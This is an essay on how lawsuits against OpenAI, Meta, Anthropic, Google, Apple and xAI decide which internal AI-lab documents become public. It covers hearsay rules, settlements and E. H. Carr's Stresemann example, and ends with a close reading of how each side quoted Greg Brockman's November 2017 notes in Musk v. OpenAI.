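The January 2026 unsealing in the OpenAI dispute probably followed this routine on a large scale. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment on four of Musk's claims and attached its exhibits to a lawyer's declaration. Musk opposed the motion with exhibits of his own, including Brockman's notes. Since summary judgment can end a claim, the higher standard applied, and anyone who wanted a page kept sealed had to give compelling reasons. Heath, writing on Friday, January 16, placed the release in the previous week, and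 Briefly's *Diary entries, text messages, and late-night emails* reports that more than 100 documents were unsealed on a Tuesday. If both describe the same release, it happened on January 6, the day before the hearing date in OpenAI's notice. *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (Swift, 2026) reported that Brockman's deposition about the notes also became public, so readers could see how he had explained them under oath.

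On this account, OpenAI's own motion made the notes public in January. If the company had gone straight to trial, the notes would probably have stayed sealed until Musk's lawyers showed them to the jury in the spring. OpenAI may still have judged the motion worthwhile, since a win would have avoided the trial.

### What each side may show the jury

A document that is already public becomes trial evidence only if the judge admits it. Gonzalez Rogers's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) limited the lawyers to exhibits they had listed in advance. Musk and the OpenAI defendants each had 24 hours of trial time, including opening statements and closing arguments, and Microsoft had eight. The lawyers marked an exhibit with an "S" if both sides agreed to admit it. Objections had to be brief, such as the single word "hearsay." By 3 p.m. each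 day, the lawyers had to make public the exhibits the judge had admitted.

Judges generally rule on an exhibit only when someone objects, so lawyers' slips affect the record. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reported that on April 30, Musk's lawyers opened the door to evidence about his $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI by failing to object to a document during his cross-examination. A judge can also exclude evidence under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Gonzalez Rogers applied this rule to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and Musk's expert on AI safety. She let him testify that AI presents substantial risks, but excluded an opinion that relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction, which he did not adopt as his own.

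The hearsay rule skews a trial record more than any other rule. Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Judges normally exclude it because the other side cannot question the speaker in front of the jury. But under Rule 801(d)(2), a party may use its opponent's own words against it. If the opponent is a company, this includes what an employee said about matters within her job while she held it, even if she had no first-hand knowledge of the facts, was guessing, or was trying to impress her boss.

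The investors can therefore show the jury the manager's email. The lab cannot use the same rule for the boss's reply, because it would be offering its own side's words. To use the reply as proof that the board decided to hold the launch, the lab needs an exception to the hearsay rule or a witness who can testify to the decision.

In the OpenAI trial, this rule gave each side a reason to quote the other. OpenAI's exhibits included a November 2015 email in which Musk suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it, and two of his tweets from early 2023 complaining about what OpenAI had become. Musk's lawyers had Brockman's notes from 2017. Each man's opponents chose the documents that showed what he thought at the time, while much of his defense came from his own testimony in 2026, when he knew what he needed to explain. A historian may find the accusation more vivid than the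 answer simply because the accusation quotes what he wrote at the time.

The dates of someone's employment can decide whether his words are admitted as evidence. In its March 25 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excluded posts from May 17, 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. The order does not name him, but the description fits Leike, who wrote on X that day that the previous day had been his last. Gonzalez Rogers called the posts hearsay without discussing his employment dates. Musk argued that he wanted them only to show why he had not sued earlier, but she found them irrelevant to that. If the executive had written the same words on OpenAI's Slack a week earlier, while still employed there, Musk's lawyers could probably have used them against the company.

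The same order excluded other material that a historian would want. Gonzalez Rogers kept out a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's removal because no trial witness had written it, along with the deposition testimony that quoted it. She allowed testimony about an *Economist* article that Toner and McCauley had written themselves. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the company had consulted lawyers about Altman's dismissal, but not that a prominent law firm had investigated it independently. These rulings protect jurors from claims that nobody can test in front of them, but historians routinely work with untested claims and have no reason to ignore what a judge excluded.

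### The exceptions, and Rule 106

A party that wants to use its own documents has a few ways around the hearsay rule. It can offer a document for a purpose other than proving that its contents are true, such as showing that a reader had received a warning. Under Rule 803(3), it can also offer a statement of the writer's state of mind at the time, such as a motive, intention or plan. If the manager had written "I plan to wait for the evals," the lab could use the sentence to show that she planned to wait. The exception does not cover a memory offered to prove the thing remembered, because otherwise anyone could prove a past event by having once written it down. It therefore does not cover the boss's reply about yesterday's board meeting.

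The distinction would matter for Brockman's notes if OpenAI offered them in its own defense. In one line that the company published in January, Brockman wrote of "Ilya feeling like we morally should not be kicking elon out." This is Brockman's report of Sutskever's feelings, so the exception does not easily cover it. OpenAI would have a better argument for applying the exception to lines about Brockman's own wishes.

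Rule 803(6) lets in business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time, and the business must have made and kept such records as a regular practice. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that the circumstances make it untrustworthy. The lab's release logs would probably qualify. A casual email usually does not, because writing it was not a regular practice. Brockman testified that he wrote in his journal when he was thinking through decisions or when something very important happened, which sounds too irregular for this rule.

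The lab's best tool for getting the boss's reply before the jury is Rule 106. When a party introduces all or part of a statement, the rule lets the other side require that party to introduce, at the same time, any other part or any other statement that in fairness the jury ought to consider with it. Until December 2023 the rule covered only written or recorded statements, and courts disagreed about whether a hearsay objection could block the missing part. The 2023 amendment extended the rule to unrecorded speech and allowed the missing part in over a hearsay objection. The lab could therefore make the investors' lawyer show the reply alongside the email, before the jurors had formed an impression. The judge might still tell them to treat the reply as context and not as proof that the board had met.

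The "in fairness" standard lets the lab add to its opponent's excerpt only if it persuades the judge that the excerpt misleads without the addition. The boss's reply an hour after the email is much easier to get in than a calm message he sent to someone else a month later. The rule applies at trial, but the public reads about most documents well before then. At summary judgment, the lab would have to file the reply itself, and reporters might not read the second brief as closely as the first.

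### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that one message in 10,000 sounds damning when someone reads it alone. That is a low rate, and many people who type for a living would do worse. The chance that a file of 50,000 messages contains at least one such message is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 0.993,

or about 99%. On average the file would contain five. In a file of 5,000 messages the chance is only about 39%. A large company that has handed over a great many documents will therefore almost always have produced something terrible, whatever its staff are like.

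A single bad-sounding message is therefore weak evidence about a company's character. Suppose one message in 500 sounds damning at a cynical lab, which makes a hundred in a file of 50,000. A careful lab with the rate above would practically never have that many, but an opposing lawyer would almost certainly find at least one in either lab's file. The number of such messages would therefore help more to tell the labs apart. But lawyers do not apply a fixed standard, and if a file is mild, they present its worst messages as equally damning.

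Damning exhibits are best counted as a share of the messages on the same subject. Companies like to point out that even a hundred of them would be only 0.2% of a file of 50,000, but most of the file is about unrelated matters such as calendars and software bugs. If only 60 messages deal with the launch and 20 of them propose skipping the tests, the relevant share is a third. This share matters for claims about habits or culture, but much less for whether a particular thing happened. If the boss had replied "Board signed off, shipping tonight," and the release logs showed a launch that night, the rest of the file would not change the conclusion that the launch took place.

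The three-week OpenAI trial had hundreds of exhibits. OpenAI alone had produced at least 39,000 pages, and Musk, Microsoft and witnesses such as Sutskever had files of their own. These counts can be compared only roughly, because exhibits vary in length. One of OpenAI's was a 282-page set of policy booklets from Fidelity Charitable, which mattered because the company argued that Musk had not personally made the cash donations he was suing over. Another was a selfie that Brockman had taken with a crowd of OpenAI employees. Many of the exhibits the lawyers chose were dull or merely friendly, and reporters then made a further selection, giving the booklets little coverage.

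### Carr on Stresemann's papers

Documents go through similar filters when no lawyer is involved. The historian E. H. Carr gave the best-known example in the first chapter of *What Is History?* (1961). Gustav Stresemann, Germany's foreign minister in the 1920s, died in 1929 and left about 300 boxes of papers. Within a few years, his secretary, Bernhard, published a selection in three volumes of some 600 pages each. Bernhard gave most space to Stresemann's dealings with the Western powers, which had brought famous successes. He included less about relations with the Soviet Union, which had taken up much of Stresemann's attention but achieved little. In 1935 an English publisher issued a translation by Sutton that left out perhaps a third of Bernhard's selection as being of little interest to English readers, which further reduced the coverage of Soviet relations.

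Carr did not accuse either man of dishonesty. Bernhard wanted to honor his employer and Sutton wanted a readable book, and Carr suspected that many published collections historians rely on are worse. The distortion came from two people making reasonable cuts in the same direction. In litigation, the people making the cuts are opponents, so each has a reason to restore what the other left out, but only on the points in dispute. If a subject matters to neither side's case, as Stresemann's Soviet policy mattered little to his admirers, no lawyer will restore it.

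Historians could measure what Bernhard had left out only because the original papers survived. In 1945 the British and American governments obtained them, photographed them and opened the copies to scholars. Court productions are rarely preserved and opened this way, although the tobacco companies' files in Minnesota were. Parties commonly agree to return or destroy confidential material when a case ends, and without the full production nobody can examine what an exhibit list omits the way Carr did for Bernhard's selection.

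Carr then applied the argument to the papers themselves. Stresemann had kept records of hundreds of conversations with the Soviet ambassador and a number with Chicherin, the Soviet foreign minister. In these records Stresemann does most of the talking and has the better arguments, while the other man is confused and unconvincing. Stresemann had made the first selection himself when he wrote down what had been said.

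Brockman's notes of his meetings with Musk carry the same risk, but they look less flattering to their author. In the extracts that OpenAI published, Musk argues that the big names on OpenAI's website have given nothing and that donors will run when they see how much money it needs. Brockman records the argument fairly fully and adds that Musk is "really not an idiot." Brockman testified that he wrote for himself, and someone writing for himself has less need to appear to have won the argument than a foreign minister writing for the files. Musk's own notes of the same meetings would be a useful check, if he made any. Carr would have expected them to show only what Musk believed had happened, since he thought Chicherin's version of the Berlin talks would have had the same limit.

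## What each kind of lawsuit reveals and leaves out

The research manager's email about skipping the evals is relevant to the investors' suit because they claim the lab lied about its safety testing. If novelists had sued the same lab for copying their books, nobody would have looked for it. The part of a lab's history that outsiders can read therefore depends on who sued it and what they had to prove.

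### Charity claims: structure, money and control

To prove breach of charitable trust, Musk had to show that he gave money for a specific charitable purpose and that OpenAI's leaders betrayed it, and to prove unjust enrichment, that they gained unfairly. His lawyers therefore asked what the founders had promised him, who controlled the nonprofit, and who got rich. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes some of what emerged. In 2015, Musk texted Altman that governance was "critical." Brockman's stake in the for-profit company is now worth $30 billion. Altman held more than $1.65 billion of stakes in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras, which later signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. Companies rarely disclose such stakes unless they are forced to.

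OpenAI's defenses gave its lawyers reason to collect Musk's own files. The company argued that he had sued too late, so it had to prove what he knew and when, which made years of his messages relevant. It also accused him of "unclean hands," claiming that he had tried to hire away its staff to build a rival. The jurors never reached that defense, but the lawyers had already gathered evidence for it.

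Musk asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to exclude all evidence about xAI's business. In her March 2026 order, Judge Gonzalez Rogers mostly refused, because his stake in a competitor bore on his credibility and motives. But she would not allow a "mini-trial" about xAI and the details of its articles of incorporation. The public can therefore read at length about how OpenAI's founders argued over profit and control, but much less about how Musk settled the same questions at his own lab.

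A claim for money also creates documents that would not otherwise exist. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that he had explained his method adequately and said that whether she agreed with him was irrelevant. Wazzan produced the figure to support a damages claim, and it is a poor guide to who built OpenAI.

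### What the OpenAI jury heard about safety

OpenAI's founders said they wanted to make advanced AI safe, and Musk accuses them of abandoning that aim. But the trial record as a whole contains little about how the company tested its models or what its safety researchers found.

In a March order before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers barred Stuart Russell, Musk's AI expert, from testifying about catastrophe, though he could still discuss companies' incentives to press ahead despite the risks. Russell had given no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices, which OpenAI said made his evidence irrelevant. She disagreed because evidence about the general risks could still help jurors decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit.

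On April 30, before the day's testimony, Molo argued again that Russell should be allowed to discuss extinction. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes him telling the judge, "We all could die because of AI." She answered that Russell could testify to the risks she had found credible, and added, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She also found it ironic that Musk, given those risks, had his own company in the same field. TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die as a result* quotes her as saying that he was "creating" such a company, while NTD has "eviscerating," almost certainly a mishearing. The court's audio stream had not yet started, so most people could not check the wording.

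Law360 reported that the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on safety or arguing about it at length. Jurors sent in questions about AI safety, but she did not let the lawyers answer them.

Russell, who testified on May 4, was the only expert Musk's side called to address the technology itself. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* concluded that he gave jurors a serious way to think about the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) but did not show that OpenAI had broken a specific founding commitment. That is unsurprising, given how general his opinions were.

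Some evidence about safety entered the trial record because it was also evidence about governance. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that on May 7 Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified that the company had shifted from research toward products and had dissolved her team in 2024. According to the newspaper, she learned at the end of that year that OpenAI would also disband Superalignment, the team Jan Leike had led. OpenAI had already disbanded that team in May 2024, so she or the reporter seems to have confused two events. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI products needed huge computing power but said that the mission did not necessarily need it.

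Jurors also saw parts of McCauley's deposition, in which she said that the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, then testified about how nonprofit boards normally behave. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that a board should not tolerate such conduct. He was taking Molo's facts as given, so his answer does not confirm that Altman skipped the review.

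Musk's own safety record got even less attention. In the trial's first week, nobody had mentioned Grok's racist posts or the explicit images it generated, some of them of children, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

Gonzalez Rogers's limits made sense in a charitable trust case where each side had a fixed number of hours. But they would have left the same thin record of OpenAI's safety work whether that work was excellent or negligible, so the thin record is not evidence of either.

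### Copyright claims: where the training data came from

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report gave no details of how the company built the training dataset, citing competition and safety. Much of what outsiders have since learned about how labs obtained books comes from copyright suits.

Authors who sue must show that the company copied their work. The company usually replies that this was fair use, a defense that depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. Licensing talks are therefore relevant, because a working market in licenses would help the authors. Because damages are higher for willful infringement, the authors' lawyers also look for signs that staff knew the books were pirated.

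Filings in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit that the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors brought in July 2023, became public in early 2025 and quoted Meta's staff on these points. In October 2022, a researcher objected to using pirated material at all. In April 2023, an engineer wrote that downloading pirated books on a company laptop "doesn't feel right." Another employee warned that licensing even one book would weaken the fair-use defense. A memo on the Llama 3 model recorded that the team had approval to use Library Genesis after someone took the question to "MZ," evidently Mark Zuckerberg.

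The authors also wanted to show why Meta was in a hurry, so their filings included messages about rivals. In October 2023, the executive in charge of generative AI at Meta wrote that the company's goal had to be GPT-4. A copyright suit can therefore reveal something about competition, but only where competition helps explain the copying. In June 2025, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use, mainly because these authors offered too little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. He said he was not declaring Meta's conduct lawful.

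*Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors filed in August 2024, revealed when Anthropic acquired books and how many, details that Judge William Alsup set out in a June 2025 ruling. An Anthropic co-founder downloaded a pirated collection called Books3 in early 2021. The company took at least five million books from Library Genesis in June 2021 and at least two million more from another pirate library in July 2022. By early 2024 it had turned to print books. It hired a former leader of Google's book-scanning project, bought books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. The aim, according to an internal planning document, was to "destructively scan all the books in the world." Alsup held that training on books was fair use, as was scanning copies the company had bought, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

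Few episodes in any lab's history are this well documented. But most of what Anthropic did in those years was irrelevant to the case. For example, the company has said that it held back an early version of Claude in 2022 out of concern about starting a race. The authors' lawyers had no reason to ask about that decision, which had nothing to do with copying books, so the case is unlikely to help a historian test the company's account.

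The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its complaint came with a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing Times articles almost word for word. The newspaper's side had produced these by prompting the model, and OpenAI replied that getting them had required manipulation. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. These should be much better evidence of what ordinary users receive, because they weren't written for a lawsuit. But they go to the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts, and the public will see only what those people include in a brief or report.

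### Antitrust claims: rivals and product plans

Antitrust plaintiffs usually have to define a market and show that a company shut competitors out of it. Their lawyers ask whom executives saw as rivals, what they planned to launch, and what they paid to get a product in front of customers.

The Justice Department's 2020 lawsuit against Google was about internet search, but it produced one of the most useful documents on the origins of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. On June 12, 2019, Kevin Scott sent Satya Nadella and Bill Gates an email with the subject line "Thoughts on OpenAI." He wrote that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in AI and that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to his chief financial officer to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft agreed to the investment the following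 month. The email became public in spring 2024.

Scott also wrote the 2018 email about OpenAI's donors that came out in Musk's suit. In that case he appears as someone who noticed a possible problem with a charity, and in the Google case as someone afraid of a competitor. He was presumably both, but neither case required anyone to compare the two emails.

A lawsuit against one company can make a competitor's records public. OpenAI was not a party to the case against Google, but its plans were relevant when the court considered remedies in spring 2025 because chatbots had become possible substitutes for search. The exhibits included a heavily redacted OpenAI strategy paper for the first half of 2025, which described turning ChatGPT into a "super assistant." Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search technology in 2024 and that Google had said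 no. He also said that OpenAI would be interested in buying Google's Chrome browser if the court forced a sale.

### What the judge in Fort Worth kept out

In the suit over ChatGPT and the iPhone in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, Magistrate Judge Hal Ray's written explanations for several refusals show how he applied the test of relevance. In January 2026, he denied X and xAI's request for OpenAI's source code. OpenAI had already handed over technical documents on the interfaces that connect other software to its models. It had also offered two compromises: neither side would rely on secret source code as evidence, or nobody would argue that the code made it technically infeasible to add Grok to the iPhone. The plaintiffs rejected both. Ray wrote that they were making a competitor choose between surrendering its most sensitive information and conceding a disputed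 point.

Ray ruled on Leike's files a couple of weeks later. X and xAI argued that Leike had probably sent or received relevant documents, while OpenAI called the request a fishing expedition. 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI* quotes Ray's finding that the files were relevant "only minimally, if they are relevant at all." He reasoned that Leike had not worked on the Apple project and had left OpenAI a month before Apple announced it.

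This ruling seems reasonable for an antitrust case. But when Leike resigned, he publicly complained that his team had struggled to get computing power, and his emails might show how OpenAI divided it between safety research and products. If investors sued OpenAI for misleading them about safety, he would probably be one of the first people whose documents they requested.

In May, Ray applied the same test to Apple in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas. He made Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, a custodian because Federighi was probably a key decision-maker on the ChatGPT deal. He refused to add Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, because the plaintiffs had not explained what Cook's files would contain that Federighi's would not. The plaintiffs also sought documents on how Apple's AI agreement with Google had come about and who else had competed for it, but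 Ray limited them to documents that mentioned exclusivity. He refused to order any documents about competition in the smartphone industry as a whole.

The plaintiffs also asked for everything behind Apple's rules on its employees' use of chatbots. They argued that Apple had publicly praised the safety of OpenAI's products while worrying enough about it to restrict their use at work. Ray replied that Apple could consider a chatbot the safest on the market and still want a policy on its use. Apple had to hand over the policies but not the discussions that led to them. Those discussions might have shown what a large customer privately thought of ChatGPT's risks, but the lawsuit was about competition.

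### Injury claims: safety tests and release decisions

Injury suits raise the questions closest to those AI safety researchers would ask. A family may argue that a company released a badly designed product, or gave no adequate warning, when it knew or should have known of the danger. The company's test results, any warnings from staff, and the identity of whoever approved the launch then become relevant.

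Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him harmful information, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to launch it before a Google event in May 2024. In October 2025 they added a claim that, before Adam's death, OpenAI had loosened its rules for conversations about self-harm.

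The evidence behind these allegations varies. The parents had found thousands of pages of their son's chats. They could support their claim about the rules with OpenAI's published guidelines, whose versions anyone can compare. But they had no access to OpenAI's internal files when they wrote the complaint, and their account of the rushed launch resembles a July 2024 *Washington Post* report that drew on people inside the company. If the family's lawyers relied on that report, historians cannot use it to confirm the complaint's account of the launch.

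In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that the family had quoted his chats without enough context, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the public could read only the family's excerpts and OpenAI's description of the rest. The quoted chats are evidence of what the model wrote, but the account of the launch is an allegation until a test log, a launch approval or a witness under oath supports it.

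In October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and their former employer, Google, in a Florida federal court. To tie Google to the product, her complaint cited interviews in which one founder had said that large companies were too worried about their brands to launch anything fun. He was publicly explaining why he had left Google while promoting a new company, so Google's own launch reviews would be much better evidence of why it had held its chatbot back. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go forward, which gave her lawyers a chance to obtain such records. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families.

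### How settlements end disclosure

After a settlement, the lawyers no longer need to file evidence to win motions or show exhibits to a jury, so whatever they have collected but not yet filed normally stays private. Settling can be the right choice for the families, since it spares them a trial about their child's death, but historians lose the release records that the trial might have made public.

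Apple's settlement with Musk's companies was kept secret even from Apple's co-defendant, OpenAI. On September 14, 2026, X and SpaceXAI dropped their claims against Apple with prejudice, so they can't bring them again. The next day OpenAI, now the only defendant, filed an emergency motion to see the terms, as Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reported. OpenAI argued that the terms might undermine the remaining claims against it. If Apple had promised to build Grok into the iPhone, for example, OpenAI could have argued that its own deal had never shut Grok out.

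Judge Mark Pittman read the settlement in private and refused to let OpenAI see it. MacDailyNews' *Judge blocks OpenAI from seeing Apple's confidential settlement with Elon Musk's X* (2026) reported that he found it irrelevant to the remaining issues and cited the courts' long-standing preference for keeping settlements confidential so that parties will agree to them. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reported the refusal on September 18, four days after the episode began. Outsiders cannot tell whether Apple paid, made concessions or gave up nothing.

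Apple's internal documents may still become public. Discovery had closed by then, so Apple had presumably already produced Federighi's files. Either remaining side could include them in its summary judgment filings or show them at a trial, which the court has discussed holding in January 2027. But Apple no longer has a defense to present, so it has little reason to file the documents that would explain its side.

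The form of a settlement also affects what becomes public. *Bartz* was a large class action brought by authors, and a judge has to approve a class settlement after notice to the class members, so the main terms are public. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files. In 2026, months after the parties had settled, the court's sealing order made parts of Anthropic's strategy memo public. The court could do this because lawyers had already submitted the memo to it. If Anthropic had settled a year earlier, the memo would probably still be confidential.

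A case can also end before anyone has to prove anything. On June 15, 2026, a California federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI, as Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported. The judge found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. At that stage a judge considers whether the allegations, if true, would make a valid claim, and does not weigh internal documents. A trial might have shown how both labs recruit researchers and guard their methods.

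### Why the labs look so different

OpenAI is by far the best-documented AI lab. Musk knew its founders, had the money to litigate for two years, and brought claims that put their motives in question. Authors, newspapers, grieving parents and competitors have also sued it. The court papers on Meta and Anthropic cover their use of books in detail but contain little about anything else. Google's antitrust record is enormous, but much of it concerns search, and the company trained its staff to write carefully and let many of their chats be deleted automatically.

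xAI is at the other end. It has been in court against OpenAI repeatedly, but the public has seen very little from inside it. OpenAI blames disappearing messages, an accusation that remains unproven. Gonzalez Rogers's refusal to hold a mini-trial on xAI's corporate structure is another reason, and it had nothing to do with how xAI's staff behaved.

Lawsuits reveal even less about labs outside the United States. Foreign courts don't have to help obtain records, even when those records matter to an American case. 9to5Mac reported that South Korea turned down xAI's request for documents from Kakao, which makes a popular Korean app, as disproportionate and too broad. Chinese law bars companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China without official approval, so a plaintiff who sued DeepSeek in California might win an order for its emails and never receive them. A lab that nobody has sued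 has no court record, however it has behaved.

These differences can easily mislead readers about the character of the people and companies involved. Someone who read only the exhibits might decide that OpenAI's founders were unusually preoccupied with money, that Meta and Anthropic were unusually careless about copyright, and that xAI was fairly dull. Those impressions largely reflect what each lab was sued over. Brockman's notes became public because Musk accused him of betraying a charity. If Anthropic's founders kept notes in 2021 while deciding how to fund their new company, no similar lawsuit has made them public, so they can't be compared with Brockman's.

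Book data allows the fairest comparison between labs, because authors have brought similar claims against OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic over roughly the same years. All three companies had to decide whether to use pirated books, and the authors sought the same kinds of messages from each. But the cases reached different stages. Meta won a ruling on fair use after its staff's doubts had become public. Anthropic settled after a mixed ruling. OpenAI spent much of 2025 arguing that its messages about deleting two book collections were privileged. If one lab's public documents include messages from an engineer with qualms and another's do not, the second lab may have had no such engineer, but it may also have had better grounds for withholding his messages or have settled before anyone needed to quote them.

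## Selective quotation in the OpenAI dispute

Even after a document becomes public, most readers see only what others quote from it. Musk's lawyers, Judge Gonzalez Rogers and OpenAI all quoted Brockman's notes of November 2017 within a few months of one another, and each started and stopped in different places. A January 2016 email about openness and the notes of a September 2017 call have also been quoted in several versions. The quoted words are nearly all accurate, but the versions give quite different ideas of what happened.

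### Brockman's notes of November 6, 2017

In their brief against summary judgment, Musk's lawyers wrote that his co-founders "secretly had other plans." As proof, they quoted Brockman's conclusion, after a talk with Sutskever, that "we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp." The founders used "b-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The lawyers also wrote that Brockman had "privately fretted about concealing their plans from Musk," and gave three more quotations in a row, in which Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him," and that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk.

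Run together like this, the quotations sound like a single confession. The lawyers' page citations show a gap, but few readers check them. The lines are well apart in the longer extracts that OpenAI published on January 16, 2026, alongside its reprint of the brief. After writing that they cannot claim to be committed, Brockman works out what to tell Musk instead: "statement must be, right now we have these concerns," and they want to see how fundraising goes. He worries about Musk starting a competitor, types "policy gradients," a machine-learning method, on a line by itself, and records Zilis asking how a nonprofit would ever raise billions. He gets to the story that Musk would correctly tell only after all this.

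The judge's order of January 15, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, falls between the two in length.

| Subject of the passage | Musk's brief, as OpenAI reprinted it | The judge's order | OpenAI's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting the b-corp | Stops at "b-corp" | Adds that it is unclear how to get there | Also gives the conversation before it |
| Not claiming to be committed | Complete, with its "if" | Complete in the facts, but without the "if" in the fraud analysis | Complete, with the statement to make instead |
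| Wanting Musk out | Absent | Included | Included |
| Musk's story about honesty | Stops before "just without him" | Complete | Complete |
| What they told Musk | Absent | Included | Absent |
| Stealing the nonprofit | Stops at "morally bankrupt" | Adds that Musk is "really not an idiot" | Also gives Musk's doubts about donors |

The most consequential cut in Musk's brief removed three words. Brockman expected Musk to say, correctly, that he and the others had not been honest "about still wanting to do the for profit just without him." Musk's lawyers ended the sentence at "for profit." Musk had spent September negotiating to run a for-profit OpenAI, so he knew that the others had wanted one. Brockman thought they were hiding that they still wanted one and meant to leave Musk out. Without the last three words, a reader would think Musk was a donor who didn't know that anyone was considering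 a company.

The line about commitment also reads differently in context. Alone, it sounds like Brockman admitting that a promise he has already made is false. Followed by the statement he planned to make instead, it reads more naturally as Brockman deciding against a promise because it might turn out to be false. In a line that Gonzalez Rogers quoted but neither side's version includes, Brockman recorded telling Musk that they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there." This supports the second reading, because it is close to the statement he had planned and stops short of a commitment.

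Even so, the judge said Brockman and Altman had told Musk that they remained committed. Her evidence is stronger for September than for November. On September 20, 2017, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay," and Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

The fuller text leaves much of Musk's complaint intact. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out," a line that Musk's lawyers did not quote in the passages OpenAI reprinted. He thought Musk's future accusation would be correct. Days later, according to the judge's order, he wrote under the heading "our plan" that "maybe we should flip to a for profit." OpenAI's post does not include that entry. The fuller text therefore weakens the charge that Brockman lied to Musk, but the charge that he concealed something from him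 survives. Concealment could still support the fraud claim, because the California definition of fraud that the judge applied covers it as well as false statements. Musk dropped the claim before it was decided.

### One date, several moments

The passages appear to come from one day. OpenAI dated both of its extracts November 6, 2017. Gonzalez Rogers cited all of these lines to Exhibit 43 and placed two meetings on that date, one between Brockman and Sutskever and one with Musk. Of the lines OpenAI reprinted, Musk's lawyers dated only the b-corp line and cited the others by page. Their brief alone therefore doesn't establish that the passages share a date, but it is consistent with both OpenAI's account and Gonzalez Rogers's.

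The b-corp line and the remark about stealing the nonprofit share a date but come from different parts of Brockman's notes. He recorded, in order, a conversation with Altman and Sutskever, a breakfast with Sutskever, an exchange with Zilis, and the meeting with Musk, which he called "definitely the best this meeting could have gone." The b-corp line is under the heading for the breakfast. The remark comes after the Musk meeting and begins "btw another realization from this." Musk's lawyers offered it as a sign that Brockman was worrying about how to hide a plan, but in context it describes something he decided would be wrong to do.

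The conversation before the breakfast also softens the word "truly," because it shows that, at least that morning, the speakers had a preference but no settled way of acting on it. Sutskever says his preferences are "not set in stone" and that he "can be made happy in the non-profit world." Altman tells the other two that if they won't be happy with the nonprofit, they should work out the b-corp.

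### What OpenAI left out of its own version

OpenAI's extract also has a gap, marked "[...]", right after the line about honesty. The post doesn't show how much is missing. The text resumes with Musk's reply ("he was like, ok"), so the missing part probably includes what Brockman had just told him, quite possibly the line Gonzalez Rogers quoted about getting more results in the nonprofit. If so, OpenAI cut a sentence that helps its case, and the omission may not have been tactical.

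The commentary beneath the extracts deserves more suspicion because OpenAI quotes lines there that the extracts do not include, so readers see them without context. According to these lines, Brockman would have preferred the b-corp but preferred the nonprofit to Tesla, and Sutskever had moral qualms about removing Musk. A list of options puts a b-corp with a suitable control structure first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting third. OpenAI accused Musk of taking the notes out of context in the same way.

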